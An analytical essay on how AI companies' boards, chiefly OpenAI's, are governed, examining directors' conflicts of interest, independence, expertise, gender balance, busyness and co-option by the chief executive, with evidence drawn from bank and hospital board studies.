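D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which offers chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Quora therefore depends on OpenAI's models, and Poe's tool for building chatbots competes with one of OpenAI's. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe. Altman said that D'Angelo had been open about the conflict, had stayed out of decisions when appropriate and had offered to leave. Directors with a conflict usually stay out of the decisions it affects, but Nell Minow, a governance expert whom Meyer interviewed, doubted that this can work when AI affects every part of a company's strategy. Yet D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, so a director with a serious commercial conflict can still be independent of the chief executive.

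Throughout his five years as an OpenAI director, Hoffman was also on the board of Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor and supplier. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival assistant called Pi. He said he left OpenAI's board in 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. A reader's comment on Loeber's post cites a news report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forced him out. If that is right, Altman used a real conflict of interest to remove a director.

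Zilis was an executive at Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and Musk is the father of her children. She testified that she told Altman and Brockman he was the father in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it, and that the board let her stay, according to Local News Matters (2026). She considered Altman a friend. She also said that she had not discussed her work at OpenAI with Musk while she was a director. According to a CNN report in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), her testimony showed that she had played a fundamental role in passing information between Musk and OpenAI at critical times, though this may refer to the years before she joined the board.

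The NYSE's family rule would probably not have covered Zilis's tie to Musk. The rule covers spouses and people who share a home, and it applies to relatives' jobs at the company itself, which Musk had left in 2018. Her tie to him became a direct conflict with a competitor in March 2023, when he started xAI and she resigned. Her independence from management is uncertain because the lawsuit she and Musk brought describes her as a former OpenAI employee but does not give the dates she worked there.

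Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman in November 2023, also runs Sierra, a company he co-founded that sells AI agents for customer service. He isn't an OpenAI executive, so he is independent of management in the usual sense. But OpenAI also sells AI tools to businesses, and the two companies could compete for the same customers. Sierra could also be a customer of OpenAI, and whether Taylor met the NYSE's test of independence would then depend on how much Sierra paid OpenAI.

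Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security firm that tests AI models for weaknesses. Gray Swan doesn't compete with OpenAI's main products, but AI developers are its natural customers. If OpenAI hired the firm, the committee Kolter chairs might have to decide on a release using evidence from a company in which he had an interest. The NYSE's automatic test for payments between companies applies to a director who is an employee of the other business, so a founder who only owned shares or gave advice could pass it. The board would still have to consider the tie under the broader "material relationship" standard.

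These conflicts also affect who remains on the board to vote. Loeber argued that Altman's dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left in 2023 (Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd) had stayed. With all three, the board would have had nine members, and the four votes against Altman would not have been a majority.

### Can independent directors protect safety?

If a board delays a model by three months for safety reasons, executives may lose bonuses, investors may lose money and a competitor may take the lead. A director with no stake in these outcomes has less to lose by voting for the delay, and can more easily vote to dismiss a chief executive who hides a danger. Executives who know they could be dismissed for this also have more reason to report problems early.

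Hwang and Kim studied pay and dismissals, so their findings support only the part of this argument about management. They did not test whether independence from investors makes a board more cautious about risk. Independence also gives a director no particular reason to care about safety. A retired executive with no ties to an AI company might approve every release because its staff seem competent, while a researcher with several ties to the industry might object.

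Independent directors also depend on management for information, and the fewer ties they have to a company, the fewer ways they have to check what its executives tell them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said that his lack of candour had hindered its work. Toner later accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024), and former directors criticised his honesty in court in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026). These accusations came from one side of a bitter dispute, but even directors who trust their chief executive need some way to check whether that trust is justified.

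One way to make boards more independent of managers is to give board committees their own staff and advisers. Listed companies already do something similar for pay and accounting. Under the NYSE's rules, the committee that sets executives' pay can hire lawyers and consultants without management's permission, and the company must pay for them. The audit committee receives reports from an outside auditor, and the company must have an internal audit function. Employees must also have a confidential and anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts.

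A safety committee could work in much the same way, with its own engineers, a budget for outside testing and a private channel for researchers who think a model is dangerous. The NYSE doesn't require a safety committee, but Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law so that AI startups must have one on the board.

Advisers would still need access to models, test results and computing power, all of which management controls. They may also have conflicts of interest. The NYSE requires the pay committee to consider an adviser's ties to management, but lets it hire an adviser who has them. An outside firm that hopes for more work from AI companies might soften its findings. A safety committee would therefore need the power to choose its own testers and to order the company to give them access.

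## Expertise, experience, gender and time

Even a safety committee with its own testers needs directors who can understand the results. Companies tend to describe all their directors as experienced, so a researcher has to ask what kind of experience each one has.

### Five kinds of expertise

The table lists five kinds of expertise that matter on an AI company's board and gives a past or present OpenAI director as an example of each.

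| Kind of expertise | A question it helps a director to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How AI is built | Is the team's account of its training methods believable? | Ilya Sutskever |
| The risks of AI | Could these tests have missed a dangerous ability? | Helen Toner |
| Security and government | Could a foreign state steal the model? | Paul Nakasone |
| Finance and law | Who would control the company after this deal? | Nicole Seligman |
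| Running large organisations | Will the staff accept this decision? | Sue Desmond-Hellmann |

Some people, such as Sutskever, who fits the first two rows, have more than one kind of expertise. But an engineer who has trained large models may never have studied how criminals could misuse them, and a policy researcher who has studied misuse may be unable to check the engineer's work. A dataset with a single column for "AI expertise" would not distinguish between them.

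Board seats are also limited, so adding one kind of expertise can mean losing another. On a board of seven, a second safety researcher may take the place of the only lawyer. Critics of OpenAI's 2023 board said that it lacked experience of governing large companies, which falls in the bottom rows of the table. Critics of the board that replaced it said that it lacked the kinds of expertise in the top rows.

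### The argument for safety experts

The argument for putting safety experts on boards has four premises:

1. Safety experts see risks that other directors miss.
2. They can judge whether what management tells them is true and complete.
3. Their colleagues on the board heed them.
4. The board can act on what they see.

If all four hold, a board with safety experts should make safer decisions. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the experts want to use their knowledge to reduce risk. That seems obvious for people who chose to work on AI safety but much less so for experts in general, and research on bankers gives some reason to doubt it.

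Because there are so few AI companies to compare, most of the evidence comes from banks, hospitals and large industrial companies, and it only partly applies to AI.

### Do experts see risks that others miss?

Like AI companies, banks sell products that outsiders find hard to understand, and their failures can hurt people who never dealt with them. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) revisits Hau and Thum's earlier study of 29 large German banks in the 2007–08 financial crisis. The researchers scored the members of each bank's supervisory board, which oversees a separate board of managers, on 14 biographical questions about education, financial experience and management experience. Banks with higher average scores lost less in the crisis.

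Public-sector banks generally had less competent boards, and several of them had disastrous losses. Part of the link between board competence and losses could therefore come from something else about public ownership, such as political pressure on lending. Hau and colleagues also list later studies from other countries and conclude that the vast majority found a significant link between competence and performance, but the results in their table are more mixed. In a study of 20 Chinese banks, for example, directors' experience of financial markets was associated with better performance, but their formal education and management experience were associated with worse performance.

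Directors' expertise also has to match the business. In 2015 Credit Suisse appointed the head of a drug company as vice-chairman and had Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, on its board. The Swiss journalist Dirk Schütz later complained that the board had very little banking expertise, and the bank suffered a liquidity crisis in 2023. One failed bank proves little, but an AI company with a board of financiers could similarly have too little expertise in AI.

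Hospitals are a closer comparison in one respect, because their experts are trained to protect people and researchers can measure patients' health. In *Clinicians on the board*, Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013) recorded the qualifications of board members at English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from 2006–07 to 2008–09. Their sample has 240 observations, one per trust per year. Clinicians made up 26% of the average board and doctors 14%.

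Trusts with a larger share of clinicians on their boards tended to get better quality ratings from the regulator, which graded them from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent), and to do better on a separate measure of patient deaths. The link was clearest for doctors, without the same support for nurses and other health professionals. The result held in tests of whether doctors were simply joining the boards of hospitals that were already successful.

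The ratings relied heavily on self-assessments, which hospitals could inflate. The researchers could also include only trusts that published full details of their boards, 60% of the total in the last year. Later reviews still support the same conclusion. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* found that all but one of the studies it covered strongly supported the benefits of clinical leaders for the quality of care. Most of the studies listed in *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* agree. Financial results were less consistent. In one study, hospitals under medical leaders had better death rates and more satisfied patients but weaker finances.

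Two differences limit how far this evidence applies to AI companies. First, most clinicians on the English boards were executives, such as medical directors, who worked in the hospital every day. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a head of safety research who sits on the board, as Sutskever did in 2023, rather than an outside academic who attends a few meetings a year. Second, doctors learn from thousands of patients whether their judgments were right. AI safety experts worry most about disasters that have never happened, and they disagree about how likely those are, so nobody can check their judgment in the same way.

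### Can experts judge what management tells them?

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outside directors helped companies that outsiders could easily understand and hurt those they could not. To separate cause from effect, they used new rules that forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied. After a wave of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required independent majorities on boards.

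The design and figures here come from a 2007 draft of the study, and the published numbers may differ. The sample covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the later rule on audit committees. Over the next five years, these companies raised their share of independent directors by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. The study uses that forced change to estimate the effect of outside directors on performance.

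They measured how hard a company was to understand by looking at the stock-market analysts who followed it. A company counted as hard to understand if few analysts covered it, if their profit forecasts were far off, or if they disagreed with each other. The average effect of adding outsiders was close to zero, but the average hid two opposite effects:

| Effect of a 10-point rise in the share of outside directors | Easy to understand | Hard to understand |
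|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (operating profit as a share of assets) | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Tobin's Q | 19% higher | 31% lower |

These effects are too large to take literally. On a board of ten, a 10-point rise is one director, and one director is unlikely to cut a company's value relative to its assets by nearly a third. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the rules on auditing and disclosure, and companies that had to replace directors may have had to make other costly changes. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, since it was the same for all three measures of how hard a company was to understand.

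AI companies are hard for outsiders to understand because they keep unreleased models secret and their own staff run most of the tests. If Duchin and colleagues' results carry over to these companies, adding independent directors who know little about AI could make a board worse at its job, and a director who can read a safety report critically should be more useful. But the study measured how easy companies were to understand and did not measure what directors knew, so any conclusion about directors' knowledge is an inference. It also measured financial results, not safety.

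Knowing a field is also different from knowing a company. Hau and colleagues list a study of 479 American banks by Fernandes and Fich, which separated directors' internal financial experience from their external experience. Internal experience was associated with more capital and fewer government bailouts, while external experience had no clear effect. A safety researcher who joins an AI company's board may therefore need a year or two to learn which teams produce reliable results and which questions executives avoid. When a crisis replaces most of a board, the board loses this kind of knowledge all at once.

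Expertise can also go out of date. Hau and Thum gave board members separate credit for recent experience of financial markets, and the case for this is stronger in AI. A director who last trained a model in 2022 would know little from experience about supervising large teams of AI agents.

### Do colleagues heed them?

A lone expert can be right and still lose every vote, and Adams and colleagues' results suggest that such a director may not stay long. Several studies of other groups suggest that having two is important.

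Kirkpatrick, Altanlar and Veronesi (2023), in *Doctors in leadership roles*, studied the senior management teams of about 130 English hospital trusts from 2013 to 2017, including the whole board and the senior managers who report to it. They matched trusts that had two or more doctors on the team to similar trusts that had fewer. The trusts with more doctors had better scores from patients and lower infection rates.

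The argument for a "critical mass" is that several doctors can support each other and are harder to treat as tokens. But by 2018 the average team had 3.4 doctors, so a trust with one doctor or none had become unusual. Such a trust may have been struggling to recruit doctors of any kind, which could harm patients regardless of who sat on its board. Matching reduces this problem only if the researchers have data on the relevant differences between trusts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also describe the wider evidence as patchy, and cite a review that rated only two of 16 quantitative studies as good.

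Paul Christiano's appointment in 2026 gave the OpenAI Foundation a second director with a safety background, alongside Zico Kolter. A second expert can confirm that a concern isn't peculiar to one person, and can keep raising it when the first is absent or has a conflict of interest.

How closely a board listens to its experts also depends on recent events. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* found strong leadership by nurses at four of six English hospital trusts. People there suggested that chief nurses had become more prominent after the Francis inquiry into deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, because boards now spent more time on the quality of care. One chief nurse described her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously". An AI company's directors might likewise listen more closely to a safety expert after an accident, although the advice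 would be more useful before one.

Directors can also defer too much to an expert on the board. If only one director understands the tests, the others may stop asking questions once that person is satisfied, and the whole board then adopts the expert's mistakes. Experts can favour their own specialty too, as Veronesi and colleagues note of some doctors on the boards of cancer networks. A researcher who has spent a decade on one danger, such as models that deceive their developers, may give too little weight to another, such as the theft of models.

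### Can the board act?

An expert's warning changes nothing if the board only receives reports. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a 2009 survey by Jiang and colleagues of chief executives and presidents at 490 American hospitals. Hospitals whose boards had a quality committee scored 6.2 on an index of patient deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were, compared with 7.9 for hospitals without one (lower is better). Hospitals also did better if the board regularly discussed quality at its meetings (6.5 against 8.6) or considered quality and safety when judging executives' performance (6.6 against 7.6).

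Telling the board how the hospital had responded to harmful incidents made no significant difference (7.0 against 6.6), possibly because a report about something already fixed gives directors nothing to decide. The survey can't show that committees save lives, since well-run hospitals may adopt every recommended practice, including ineffective ones. But the results give a reason to study what a board can do with information as well as whether it gets any.

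At a company without a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, directors who think a model is dangerous may have to take the much more drastic step of persuading the full board to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes going further than such a committee for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving one wider permissions.

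Approval before training matters because some dangers could arise before release. Staff might use a powerful model inside the company for months, or thieves might steal it. A government project would have no investors threatening to withdraw money, and its staff could not easily move together to a rival. A company's board could formally have the same authority but find the consequences of using it too damaging, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023.

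### Experts with other loyalties

The evidence on bankers is the best reason to doubt that knowledge alone makes directors careful or loyal. In *Financial expertise of directors*, Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) studied 282 large American companies outside the financial industry and found that bankers on boards had considerable influence but didn't always use it to benefit shareholders. According to their 2007 draft, the data cover 1988 to 2001, and a commercial banker sat on the board in 27% of company-years.

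Companies with a commercial banker on the board took out loans that were about $347 million larger, after controlling for company size and other factors. The extra money went mainly to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. When a director's own bank was one of the lenders, loans were about $911 million larger among companies that could already borrow easily and $213 million larger among those that found borrowing harder. This pattern fits the interests of banks, which want safe customers, better than those of shareholders, who want profitable projects.

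Companies might recruit bankers because they already plan to borrow. To test this, the researchers used a banking crisis that began in the late 1970s and made bankers less attractive as directors. Companies that happened to fill many seats between 1976 and 1985 had fewer bankers on their boards for years afterwards. Using this difference in timing, the researchers again found that companies with more bankers relied less on their own cash to pay for investment, though the evidence was weaker (significant only at the 10% level).

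Companies whose boards included investment bankers, who earn fees from takeovers, tended to make worse takeovers. In the five days around a bid, share prices fell by an average of 1.33% relative to the market at companies with an investment banker on the board and 0.32% at other companies (p = 0.11 before the researchers adjusted for other differences). Güner and colleagues found little sign that financial experts without such conflicts of interest had any effect.

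A later study, reported by Carrier Management (2014), covered nearly 2,500 acquisitions from 1999 to 2008 and looked only at directors who were investment bankers with no conflict of interest. The stock market's reaction to bids was 0.8% better at companies with such a director, worth about $36 million to shareholders. Together with the earlier study, this suggests that the same expertise can help or hurt depending on who else pays the expert. An executive from a cloud provider, for example, may understand AI very well and still favour a training run that uses a lot of cloud computing.

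Experts can also raise risk when no outside employer is involved. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–08 crisis and did worse during it. A 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers between 193 and 322 banks and similar institutions in each year from 2003 to 2008, all with at least $1 billion in assets. It counts directors as experts if they worked in finance, held a finance job in another kind of company, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008.

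The average bank's shares lost 40% of their value in 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of experts on the board was associated with a further loss of about 5%. Controlling for property lending and other exposures removed this link in the full sample, but not among large banks. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses.

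In a 2011 summary of their work, Minton and colleagues offer two explanations. Financial experts may understand that shareholders collect the gains from a risky bet while others bear part of the loss, and may favour risk because their duty is to shareholders. Or they may be comfortable with complicated products because they know them well. The researchers found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve existing plans. But no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley had forced changes on some of the banks, so banks that already wanted to take risks may have attracted such directors.

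These results seem to contradict those from Germany. Both may be true if the first few competent directors prevent basic mistakes, while adding more mainly makes a board bolder. The two studies also define expertise differently. Hau and Thum counted general education and management experience, which may help directors question a plan without making them enthusiastic about it.

Both of Minton and colleagues' explanations could apply to AI. Investors in an AI company would share in the profits from a powerful model, while the public would bear much of the harm from a disaster. People who have built models for years may also be less worried about them than outsiders. Knowledge of how AI is built could therefore make a board less cautious, even if knowledge of its risks makes a board more cautious. That is a good reason to record the two kinds of knowledge separately, along with what directors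 did and said about risk before they joined.

A committed safety expert may still face a conflict of duties. *Addressing the consequences of the corporatization of reproductive medicine* points out that a doctor's duty to patients can clash with a director's duty to the company. A safety researcher who must serve an ordinary company's shareholders faces a similar conflict. The conflict is less serious at OpenAI Group because it has a stricter rule on safety decisions. At Anthropic, some of the safety experts have been trustees, who elect directors but have no duty to run the business.

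Requiring expertise by law may have little effect. Since 2009, German law has required the members of a bank's supervisory board to collectively have the knowledge, skills and experience they need. Hau and colleagues rescored the 17 surviving banks in their sample in 2023 and found that most had improved only slightly and that public-sector banks still lagged behind. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010. The researchers blame the vague legal standard, and "AI expertise" would be at least as easy to interpret loosely.

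### Gender

Women hold few seats at private AI companies. In October 2025, the office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the wife of California's governor, published a study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies based in the state. Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*, reported that women held 15% of board seats and that more than 40% of the boards had no women at all. Companies with more funding had more women:

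| Funding raised | Seats held by women | Boards with no women |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to $99 million | 9% | 62% |
| More than $100 million | 19% | 32% |

The number of all-male boards mostly follows from the low overall share of women directors. If every board had five members and companies drew them at random from a pool that was 15% women, 44% of boards would have no women (0.85⁵). That share would be 62% if the pool were 9% women and 35% if it were 19%. Real boards vary in size and companies don't choose directors at random, but the figures give little sign that women are concentrated on a few boards.

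Hinchliffe attributes the low share of women partly to how startups fill board seats. Founders and investors hold most of the seats, both groups are mostly men, and boards often look for new members among people they already know. Companies with more money may add directors with experience in operations or sales, fields where they find more women.

It is harder to say whether this affects safety. The most relevant evidence comes from medical products. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, studied 4,271 recalls by 92 listed American companies from 2002 to 2013. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the results. Women made up 14% of the average board.

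When a board's share of women rose by one standard deviation, the company recalled its most dangerous products 16 days sooner after learning of the defect, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. It also issued 30% more recalls for minor defects, about three more per company over the study period. Companies have more freedom to avoid minor recalls, so the researchers interpret the increase as a sign that these boards followed the rules more closely.

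Roddel (2020), in *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*, gives a larger figure, 28 days or 35%, because it compares boards that included women with all-male boards. For the most dangerous products, recalls were no faster with one woman on the board, but they were faster with two and faster still with three. This resembles the result for doctors in hospitals, and suggests that the number of allies a director has may matter as much as the attribute they share.

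A company might add women to its board at the same time as it becomes more careful for other reasons, such as a new chief executive. Wowak and colleagues ran several checks, including tests for reverse causality, and the pattern held. But medical companies work under a regulator that grades defects by severity and expects recalls, while an AI company often has to decide for itself how serious a flaw in its model is and may be able to fix it without withdrawing anything. The study is evidence that a board's membership can affect how quickly a company admits a dangerous mistake, but it doesn't show that women would be more worried than men about advanced AI.

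A board's gender balance is also a poor proxy for its expertise. Between November 2023 and March 2024, women's share of OpenAI's board rose from two of six to three of seven, while its directors with a safety background left.

### Time

Even a respected expert needs time to read board papers. Researchers usually call directors "busy" if they serve on three or more boards. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) examined a large sample of American industrial companies. Those where most outside directors were busy were less profitable, had a lower market value relative to book value, and were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. In that last respect, boards with a majority of independent but busy directors looked no different from boards that insiders controlled.

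Investors tended to welcome the departure of busy directors, which suggests that they also thought such directors had too many commitments. But companies compete for able directors, so the busiest may also be the best connected and most experienced. Serving on three boards was also quite ordinary at large companies. The average director in Güner and colleagues' sample held two other directorships.

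The usual count of board seats suits AI companies badly because it ignores full-time jobs. A retired executive with three board seats would count as busy, while a chief executive with a seat on one other company's board might not, despite almost certainly having less time. When OpenAI announced its new directors in March 2024, Fidji Simo was running Instacart, chairing its board and serving as a director of Shopify. Nicole Seligman had no full-time executive job but sat on the boards of three other listed companies, and both would have counted as busy. Three of the six directors from outside OpenAI's management were leading other companies, namely Simo, Adam D'Angelo at Quora and Bret Taylor at Sierra.

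Sitting chief executives bring current experience of running a business, and they don't depend on an AI company for their income. They are least likely to have time in a crisis, when a board may have to meet every day at short notice and their own companies may be in trouble for the same reason. Serving on a safety committee can also take a lot of time in ordinary months. If a company releases a new model every few weeks, committee members have to read test results, question staff and perhaps ask for more tests before each release, often while competitors are launching their own models.

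OpenAI later hired Simo as its chief executive of applications, which gave her far more time for the company but ended her independence from its management. A company could instead pay a few outside directors enough to make safety oversight their main job. They could still qualify as independent under the NYSE's rules, but a director who lives on those fees has more to lose by voting against the people who decide on reappointment.

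## Who chooses the directors, and how that power is measured

A person who can appoint or remove several directors has more power than a director with one vote, because they can change the outcome of later votes. If Meta's directors outvoted Mark Zuckerberg, he could use his shares to replace them. Sam Altman had a seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 but no right to appoint or remove directors, so he had no formal way to stop a majority that had turned against him.

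Charters and stock-market filings usually show who has the right to appoint directors. They show much less about who suggested a candidate or talked the board out of another, and a chief executive with no appointment right can do both. Researchers have tried to measure this informal influence in several ways, but none works well at every AI company.

### Bargaining over an empty seat

Some boards supervise their chief executive well even though the chief executive helped to choose them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built an economic model to explain how. It treats each vacancy as a negotiation between the chief executive and the sitting directors, although they may never discuss it openly. In the model, the more able the directors think the chief executive is compared with possible successors, the less independent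 the board becomes.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. The directors want to fill an empty seat with an independent person, who they think has a one-in-five chance each year of catching a mistake that would cost the company $30 million, so they value that person at $6 million a year. The chief executive wants the seat to go to a friend and threatens to leave otherwise. The table shows the yearly profit, in millions of dollars, that the directors expect from each choice.

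| Situation | Chief executive stays, independent director | Chief executive stays, friend | Best successor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After good results | 100 | 94 | 90 | The friend gets the seat |
| After a bad year | 93 | 87 | 90 | The independent director gets the seat |
| After a second bad year | 88 | 82 | 90 | The board dismisses the chief executive |

After good results, the directors would rather accept the chief executive's friend on the board than lose a chief executive who threatens to leave. After a bad year, they would rather lose the chief executive, so the threat no longer works, and a chief executive who wants to keep the job has to accept the independent director.

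If the board dismisses the chief executive in the third row and most of the staff threaten to leave, the company might make only $20 million under a successor. The directors think no better of the chief executive than before, but $82 million is far more than $20 million, so they take the chief executive back and can hardly refuse the friend a seat. The model therefore predicts that a chief executive who survives dismissal because nobody else could hold the company together will get a less independent board than before. It doesn't predict this for one who survives by a single vote while good successors are available.

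OpenAI only partly fits this prediction, because Altman came back without a board seat and the departing directors had to agree to their replacements. The chief executive's advantage can also be temporary. If the board finds a successor whom the staff would accept, the figure in the successor column rises again and the directors regain their bargaining power. A board that wants the power to overrule its chief executive on safety therefore has a good reason to keep a possible successor ready.

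Evidence for the model is mixed. Hermalin and Weisbach (2001) surveyed earlier research in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* and concluded that boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. But Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, found that a chief executive's time in office had only a small effect on the board, much smaller than the tendency of boards to stay as they were. They also found that investors reacted positively when powerful chief executives died in office. If those executives had owed their power purely to being hard to replace, their deaths should have been bad news for investors. Some had probably become powerful enough to keep their jobs after they stopped being the best person for them.

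### Co-option

Outsiders can't observe these negotiations, but they can often find out when each director joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used those dates to define co-option:

Co-option = directors who joined after the current chief executive took office / all directors on the board

Coles and colleagues calculated the share of directors who had joined the board under the current chief executive, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is based on the idea that these directors are more likely to owe their seats, and some loyalty, to that person. Across large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010, the average was 0.47, even though 69% of directors counted as independent.

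Chief executives with more co-opted boards were safer in their jobs. Companies are normally more likely to force out a chief executive after the company's shares do worse than the market. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation (0.32, or about three directors on a board of ten) above its average. The researchers had to guess which departures were forced, so they counted everyone who left before the age of 60, which must include some people who left for a better job.

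The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year, but pay was not tied more closely to company results. Investment in buildings and equipment was about 3% higher, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for industry instead of comparing each company with itself over time.

The usual measure of independence explained little once co-option was taken into account. Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive seemed no stricter than other co-opted directors. Boards were stricter when they had more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office. These directors made up about 34% of the average board.

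Co-option tends to rise the longer a chief executive stays, and chief executives may stay longer because they are good at the job. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that time in office could predict. Most of their results held, but the result on dismissals was no longer statistically significant in one of the stricter tests (p = 0.195).

They also used the stock exchanges' 2002 rules, which forced some companies to add independent directors. Since the new directors joined under the sitting chief executive, the rules also made these boards more co-opted. Among these companies, co-option again went with higher pay and safer jobs for chief executives, but the evidence on dismissals was weaker and there was no clear effect on investment. The estimated effect on pay was almost four times as large as in the main analysis, so its direction is more trustworthy than its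 size.

Co-option may also have benefits. Coles and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that it was associated with a higher market value, relative to assets, at companies that depend heavily on research or face unusual risks. AI companies fit this description well, so their investors might prefer a co-opted board. A chief executive who doesn't fear dismissal may be more willing to back a project that takes years to pay off, but that security could also put the public at risk by making it harder to stop a chief executive who is taking too much risk with a model.

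### Co-option at OpenAI

Altman was already on OpenAI's board when he became chief executive in March 2019, so the table doesn't count him as a co-opted director. It does include him in the board's size.

| Date | Directors | Joined under Altman | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 9 | 2 or 3 | 22% or 33% |
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 1 (Toner) | 17% |
| March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| August 2024 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

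The first row is uncertain because Shivon Zilis may have joined at about the time Altman became chief executive. Either way, co-option fell in 2023, when Zilis and Will Hurd left, and was unusually low when the board dismissed Altman. By August 2024 only Altman and Adam D'Angelo remained from the board of early 2019. Anyone who joins while Altman is chief executive counts as co-opted, so Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in 2026, counts the same as a friend of Altman's would.

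Independent directors who joined before Altman became CEO went from holding two of six board seats (D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) to one of nine. The one who remained was D'Angelo, and the count treats him as independent even though his company, Quora, does business with OpenAI.

The figures for 2024 also depend on how one treats the five days in November 2023 when Altman was out of office. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board as part of the agreement that brought him back, so if his return started a new term, it is debatable whether they joined "after" he took office. If they are not counted as co-opted, co-option in March 2024 was three in seven, or 43%, slightly below the average that Coles and colleagues found.

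They also propose a version that weights directors by how long they have served, on the theory that influence grows with time. In March 2024 Taylor and Summers had each served for less than four months and the other newcomers had only just arrived, while D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, had been on the board since 2018. Co-option was therefore below 10% on this version, although the unweighted measure shows that the board had changed almost completely.

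Helen Toner is a hard case for either version. She was the only co-opted director in November 2023, yet she voted to remove Altman, while Greg Brockman, who had been on the board longer than Altman had been chief executive, was ready to follow him to Microsoft. A pattern across thousands of boards can hold despite a few exceptions, but on a board of six, the exception can be the only co-opted director. Toner's case also shows that a director who joins under a chief executive isn't necessarily that person's choice. If she inherited Holden Karnofsky's seat, as Loeber believed, she may have owed it more to Open Philanthropy than to Altman.

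The measure doesn't work at a company whose founder still runs it, because nearly everyone else on the board joined after the founder did. On a board of ten with one founder, co-option is 90% whether the other nine are the founder's friends or harshest critics. At Anthropic, even directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would count as co-opted by Dario Amodei, who has been chief executive since the company began. At Alphabet, co-option would measure the influence of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over directors, even though the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have the votes to choose them.

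### Looking for the person who chose

Another way to measure this power is to compare new directors' backgrounds with those of the chief executive and the existing directors. Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, did this for 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991. They reasoned that people prefer to appoint others like themselves, so whichever side a new director resembled had probably made the choice. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Greater similarity between the chief executive and the board was also followed by more generous pay for the chief executive.

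At OpenAI, the test gives only weak evidence. Of the five new directors who had joined by March 2024, Taylor and Fidji Simo had led technology companies, as Altman had, and none had the safety background of two or three of the earlier directors. But the other three were a physician, a lawyer and an economist, whose backgrounds were not much like Altman's or those of the people they replaced. The test also works only if each side wants directors like itself, and after a crisis both sides might prefer well-known outsiders whom neither can easily object to.

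A simpler measure is whether the chief executive has a formal role in choosing directors. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, counted chief executives as involved if they sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence. In an earlier draft, Shivdasani and Yermack (1998) also reported that such directors were more likely to sit on many other boards.

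This measure has since become almost useless for large American companies. Coles and colleagues found that 54% of chief executives were involved in 1998 but only 1.9% in 2010, after the stock exchanges had told companies to keep them off nominating committees. Chief executives can still suggest names informally or find a way around the rule. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) describes how Hewlett-Packard let its new chief executive, Leo Apotheker, join a special committee to find directors in 2011. The committee chose four people with professional ties to him, and investors heavily criticised the board.

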